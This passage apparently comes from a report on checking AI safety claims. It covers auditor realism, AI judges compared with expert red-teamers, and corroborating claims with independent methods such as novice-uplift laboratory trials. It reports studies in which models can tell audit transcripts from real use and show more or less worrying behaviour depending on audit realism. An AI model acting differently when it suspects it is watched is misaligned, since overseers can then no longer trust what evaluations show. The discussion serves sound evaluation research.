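Models may also behave differently because they can tell that an audit isn't real. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 10% of the time. When the auditor revised each of its messages to seem more natural, that rose to 26%, well short of the 50% expected if the model couldn't tell them apart. The more realistic audits drew out more worrying behaviour from three of the four models and less from GPT-5.5. An auditor's realism can therefore affect how models compare, which is a serious problem for a stand-in.

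Comparisons with people have mostly looked at how transcripts are judged. Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled 65 transcripts by hand for signs that the model had noticed the test. A judge that scored one quality at a time agreed with their labels better than Petri's default judge did. Slater and colleagues used no human judges, and their three AI judges agreed only moderately with one another. Neither study tested whether AI auditors find the same problems as expert red-teamers.

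To test that, researchers could give auditors and expert teams the same unchanged versions of several models and see whether both rank them in the same order. Expert searches vary too, so each model would need more than one team. Until someone does this, a problem an auditor finds is still useful, because people can examine the transcript and try to reproduce the behaviour, but an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence of what skilled people would find.

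### Confirmation by a different method

A second team can also investigate the same claim with a different method instead of a stand-in. A stand-in is useful only to the extent that it has been shown to predict the result of another test. A second method doesn't have to predict that result, because it gives its own evidence about the claim. For example, if a developer says that its model doesn't help novices make a virus, one team might run a laboratory trial while another studies how novices use the model and where its advice fails.

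Agreement between two methods is most informative when they have different weaknesses. Suppose a checker thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each method gives the right answer 80% of the time. If one method supports the claim, the checker's confidence should rise to 80%. If the other also supports it and their errors are independent, confidence should rise to 94%. But if both methods relied on the same judge and always made the same mistakes, confidence should stay at 80% after the second result. Two automated audits that use the same judge are closer to that case than an automated audit and an expert search are.

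A disagreement between two teams doesn't show which one is wrong, and sometimes neither is. The computer-based study and the laboratory trial may both be right, since AI can help people answer questions about biology without helping them finish an experiment. But a disagreement can point to what someone should check next. For example, after Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined the DNA task, bad advice and poor technique both remained possible explanations for the failures.

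Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial, and a repeat with newer models would test the two explanations. If bad advice was the main obstacle in 2025, many more novices should choose workable materials and methods, and more should finish the DNA task. If they choose correctly but still fail at the bench, that would support the explanation based on hands-on skill.
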